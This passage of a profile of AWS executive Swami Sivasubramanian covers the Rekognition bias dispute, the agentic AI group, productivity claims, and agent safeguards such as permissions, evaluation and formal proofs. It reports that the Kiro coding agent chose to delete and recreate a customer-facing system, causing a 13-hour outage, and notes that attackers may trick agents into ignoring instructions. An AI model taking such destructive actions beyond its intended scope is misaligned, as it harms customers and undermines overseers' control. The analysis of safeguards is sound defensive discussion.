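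Matt Wood, who managed AI at AWS, replied that estimating gender differs from identifying a person, and that the researchers had not used the latest version of the software. He was right about the first point, since the audit doesn't show how often police would identify the wrong person. But it found that a feature Amazon was selling worked much worse for one group than for others, and a later version would not correct the errors customers had already received.

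Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, also defended the service in public. He acknowledged that people could use it to do harm but said Amazon had received no reports of abuse, according to Biometric Update. Sivasubramanian does not appear to have commented on the dispute. He could have heard from one of the auditors later, because Raji was among the experts who advised the national committee on AI safety in 2024.

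In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred police from using Rekognition's face recognition for one year. The company said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass suitable rules. In May 2021, it extended the ban "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021).

The halt is still in force under AWS's May 2026 service terms, which bar police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to help find missing people. But the terms also set separate rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use the feature in such investigations, which implies that some of these agencies may do so. They must have a trained person examine the evidence independently before taking any action that could affect someone's civil liberties. They must also tell the public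 that they use face recognition, and they need a court order or similar review for sustained surveillance of a person, except in an emergency.

After the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation of its halt on police use. In Britain, a former employee has alleged in a lawsuit that Amazon broke its promise by selling the service to UK police. Amazon says it has kept its word, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

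## What does he lead now, and what does he say makes AI agents trustworthy?

In March 2025, AWS set up a separate group for AI agents and put Sivasubramanian in charge. He would report directly to Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive. Garman wrote in an internal email that agentic AI could be "the next multi-billion business for AWS", according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS forms new group focused on agentic AI* (2025).

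The job grew in July 2026, when the group became "Agentic AI & Emerging Technologies". Sivasubramanian described emerging technologies as work that "doesn't fit neatly into a team because it doesn't exist yet", GeekWire reported. One of his new areas is neurosymbolic AI, which combines language models with formal logic. His teams' main products are:

| Product | What it does |
|---|---|
| Kiro | Turns a request into written requirements, a design and tests, and then writes the code |
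| Amazon Quick | Searches an employee's email, calendar, chats and documents, answers questions and carries out tasks |
| AWS Transform | Updates old software |
| AgentCore | Runs agents that customers build, and gives them memory, monitoring and access controls |
| AWS Context | Maps how the items in a company's data relate to one another, so that agents can look this up |

He does not run Amazon's research on frontier models, the most capable AI models. Pieter Abbeel leads that work in a separate organization.

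Sivasubramanian explained how an agent differs from a chatbot in his December 2025 keynote at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatically generated transcript, records his example of a website that loses 40% of its traffic in a few days. A chatbot suggests looking at the server logs and any recent changes, while an agent finds the pages that lost visitors, checks the latest code changes, reads the error logs, and files a bug report with a proposed fix for engineers to review. To do this, the agent needs access to the company's systems, which also means it can damage them.

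### Small teams and early prototypes

Sivasubramanian divided his organization into dozens of small teams. Many follow Amazon's old rule that two pizzas should feed a team. He told GeekWire in June 2026 that six to eight people can now complete projects that once took 30 to 40.

Amazon teams traditionally start by writing a mock press release and a list of likely questions, and revise both until everyone agrees on what to build. Sivasubramanian noticed that AI coding tools had made a working demo quicker to produce than these documents, so he now has his teams build the demo first for low-risk ideas.

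The desktop version of Amazon Quick is his main example. He said that by late January 2026, he and others on the team had concluded that AI models were good enough to be useful office assistants if connected to the systems people use at work. He brought together about six engineers. About 200 Amazon employees were using the app after six weeks and 10,000 after ten, and Amazon released it on April 28, three months after the project began. The team wrote the press release and questions only once the app was in beta testing.

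Vogels gives more of the credit to the team. In All Things Distributed's *A return to two-pizza culture*, he writes that several scientists had been thinking about the same problem, and that one of them, Thomas Delteil, stayed up all night building the first prototype with Kiro. Sivasubramanian saw it within a week and gave the project his full support, and three engineers joined. On this account, his contribution was to recognize a good idea and find people for it. The team has since grown to several hundred, so the six engineers behind the app's quick release are not a guide to how many people it takes to run it.

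Sivasubramanian tries to limit how many decisions need his approval, because a delay of four or five days can add as much as 10% to a team's schedule. He says his division is doing more with the same number of people. Amazon as a whole has cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since late 2025, and Jassy, now its chief executive, expects AI to shrink the corporate workforce over time.

### The claim of a 4.5-fold gain

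In the June 2026 Amazon post *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, Sivasubramanian reported a median 4.5-fold productivity gain, with some teams gaining more than tenfold. The figure comes from Amazon Stores, the company's retail business, where ordinary development teams used Kiro and other AI tools on their normal work. Amazon counted the features each team released per sprint, a short, fixed period of work, and compared that with the team's own earlier rate.

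Features vary in size, so this measure can overstate improvement. A team that goes from releasing two features per sprint to nine has improved 4.5-fold by this count. But if it has also begun to split each feature into three smaller ones, its nine new features are equivalent to three old ones, and the real gain is 1.5-fold. Amazon adjusted the counts for past performance, but the post doesn't explain how, or whether the adjustment accounts for size. A count of features also doesn't show whether customers wanted them.

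Sivasubramanian argued that new tools were not enough. Of more than 50 teams in the study, the 25 that also changed how they worked did better than those that only added AI. This comparison is more useful than the headline figure because both groups had AI tools. But the post doesn't explain how Amazon chose which teams would change their methods, and more enthusiastic or better-run teams might have improved faster anyway.

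Two other examples in the post had special conditions. Six senior engineers rebuilt the software that runs models on Bedrock in 76 days, although Amazon had expected the job to take 30 developers 12 to 18 months. Nobody tested that estimate by doing the work the old way. At Prime Video, six engineers spent ten days in one room with few meetings and no other duties, after a colleague had prepared their tasks for three weeks. They cut the estimated length of a project from 90 weeks to 24. They attributed the gain to three factors of 1.5 each, which multiply to about 3.4, slightly less than the 3.75-fold reduction in the estimate. One of the factors was freedom from interruptions, which a team could get without AI.

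Surveys outside Amazon give lower figures. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked people how much AI tools had changed their work. The median answers were a threefold increase in speed but a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of the work. METR suspected that even these answers might be too high. Amazon's claim is also about speed, and a team that releases features 4.5 times as fast has not necessarily produced 4.5 times as much value.

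### How he rebuilt an old replication engine

Sivasubramanian tried the new way of working himself in early 2026. Jet-lagged in a hotel room in India, he decided to use Kiro to rebuild a replication engine, which keeps copies of data in sync. He and Allan Vermeulen, one of Amazon's first distinguished engineers, had spent four months writing the original version by hand nearly 20 years earlier. That version still supports DynamoDB and S3, AWS's file storage service. The story he told GeekWire identifies a specific piece of software he helped write, which the published accounts of Dynamo and DynamoDB do not.

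He expected the agent to finish quickly, but he spent four nights going back and forth with it and supervising every step. On the fifth night he realized he had given Kiro no way to test its own work. He wrote a proper specification and set up a testing environment, and Kiro then finished the engine in about two hours.

A test for this kind of software might shut down one of three servers during a write, then check that the other two still hold every change the system has confirmed. An agent can use such a test to run its code, find that a change has disappeared, and correct the fault, so a person doesn't have to find and explain each mistake.

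The two hours don't include the time Sivasubramanian spent on the specification and the tests, or the four failed nights, which may have taught him what to specify. He had also built the same thing before. He never put the new engine into service, so it has not faced the real failures that the original has handled for years.

He concluded from the experience that building software no longer holds teams back. "The bottleneck is about crafting the right specification and the tests," he told GeekWire. His June post recommends that teams define the finished result before an agent writes any code, and let the agent run all the tests on its own machine. Some Amazon teams that work this way write only 1–2% of their code by hand. Their engineers still have to decide what the software should do, and tests can't catch mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

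### Permissions, evaluation and human approval

Sivasubramanian applies similar reasoning to agents that companies use in daily business. In his 2025 keynote, he complained that many agents never get beyond a demonstration because their developers did not design them for real use. He wanted companies to control what an agent can access, test how it behaves, and keep a record of what it does.

Sivasubramanian particularly emphasized permissions. "Without proper security controls, agents can inadvertently access or expose sensitive data", he said. An agent told to leave customer records alone might misunderstand, or an attacker might trick it into ignoring the instruction, so AgentCore checks each attempt to use a tool against a separate policy. In his June 2026 keynote in New York, he said that each policy works "outside the agent's code, where the agent can't bypass it", according to SiliconANGLE's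 *Five thoughts from Swami Sivasubramanian's keynote at AWS Summit* (2026). He also said that Quick records who acted, what data they touched, where it went and whether the policy allowed it.

Evaluation means testing an agent before customers use it. AgentCore can run an agent through thousands of simulated situations, and Sivasubramanian said this means you no longer have to "cross your fingers and hope for the best". These tests find common problems but don't guarantee good results. In the same speech, he introduced Nova Act, a service for agents that operate websites, and said it was 90% reliable on the types of office work it had trained for. At that rate, about 100 of every 1,000 such tasks would still fail.

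His position on human approval is less settled. In his website example, engineers review the agent's fix, but he also promoted agents that work for hours or days without intervention. In New York, he argued that a company's progress "has a ceiling" if people must coordinate every step. He seems to want people to set the limits and review important results, while the agent handles the steps in between. That makes the limits more important, as AWS learned in the same month as his 2025 keynote.

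### The Kiro disruption

The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that a customer-facing AWS system was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro make changes to it. Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also found that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval.

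Amazon blamed the disruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". In its public reply, the company said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. An engineer had broader permissions than expected. Kiro asks for authorization before it acts unless the user changes that setting.

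Amazon employees told the newspaper that a second incident involved Amazon Q Developer, the company's other coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

Accounts of the December disruption differ more about how to describe it than about what happened. Amazon did not deny that Kiro was involved but called its involvement a coincidence. Amazon is right that access controls failed, since an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But those controls exist to limit the damage from a bad decision, and Kiro reportedly made that decision. AWS afterwards required a second person to review changes to its live systems, adding to the human approval that agents are supposed to make less necessary.

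The argument continued in March. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC and the Financial Times, reported that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone removed the reference to AI before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

### From tests to proofs

Sivasubramanian's fourth safeguard is automated reasoning. He said in 2025 that AWS had turned to it after an early version of Kiro's command-line tool sometimes invented commands. AWS's machine-learning scientists asked its automated reasoning team for help, and they began using logic to check the language model's output.

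He left the detailed explanation to Byron Cook, the scientist who leads AWS's work in the field. Cook described several ways to combine the two technologies. In the simplest, a logic program checks the model's answer, and if the answer breaks a rule, the model tries again. AgentCore can also translate a rule from plain English into Cedar, a formal language for permissions. Cook's example was a rule that lets an agent examine a company's live systems to diagnose a fault but not change them. Once the rule is in Cedar, software can check it mathematically for conflicts with the company's other requirements.

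AWS took the idea further on December 1, 2026, when it previewed Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to prove that an agent will stay within set limits. Shawn Bice, who joined from Microsoft in May to lead AWS's Automated Reasoning Group, gave the example of an airline whose agent rebooks 100,000 passengers a day. A 1% error rate could strand 1,000 of them. Greenlight examined the agent's tools and business rules, proposed a rule that no passenger be left stranded, and proved that the rule holds, according to Faye's *AWS executives* (2026).

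The airline would struggle to get that assurance from testing alone. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test bookings without a mistake. To be 95% confident that the agent fails less than once in 100,000 bookings, the airline would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, and all of them would have to resemble real requests.

A proof can cover every case at once. Suppose, in a much simplified version, that the agent has one tool for reserving seats and another for cancelling bookings, and a policy blocks every cancellation until the passenger has a confirmed replacement. Automated reasoning can check every order in which the agent could use the two tools and show that none leaves a passenger without a booking. The language model can still make mistakes, but the policy blocks any cancellation that violates it.

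The airline still has to decide whether the rule is right and complete. If "not stranded" means only that a passenger has a confirmed booking, the agent can obey the rule by moving someone to a flight next week, or by putting a child and her parents on different planes. The proof also depends on correct information. If the reservation system lists a seat that doesn't exist, the agent can follow every rule and still leave someone at the airport. And when a storm cancels more flights than the airline can replace, there won't be enough seats for everyone, whatever rules the agent follows.

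In *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, Wheatley (2026) wrote that companies will have to test each rule only once. That can be true only while the agent's tools and rules stay the same, because a new tool may offer a way around the old policy. Greenlight's practical value is hard to judge from a preview. TheCUBE analyst John Furrier predicted that it could "open the floodgates" for business use of agents, but theCUBE was a paid media partner of the conference, as Faye (2026) disclosed in *AWS re:Invent takeaways*. AWS also has a strong commercial interest in that prediction. AFP's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026) described the company as betting on safeguards and lower prices while Microsoft and Google close the gap.

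Greenlight fits the neurosymbolic AI work Sivasubramanian took on in July, but Bice presented it, and the available accounts don't credit Sivasubramanian with designing it. AWS advertised Sivasubramanian's December 2 keynote as a talk about databases, analytics and context for agents.

Sivasubramanian mostly discusses risks to companies that use agents, such as leaked data, unreliable results and unauthorized actions. The coverage cited above of his 2025 and 2026 speeches and interviews contains no remarks by him on catastrophic risk from AI or on people losing control of advanced systems. He may have addressed these subjects elsewhere.
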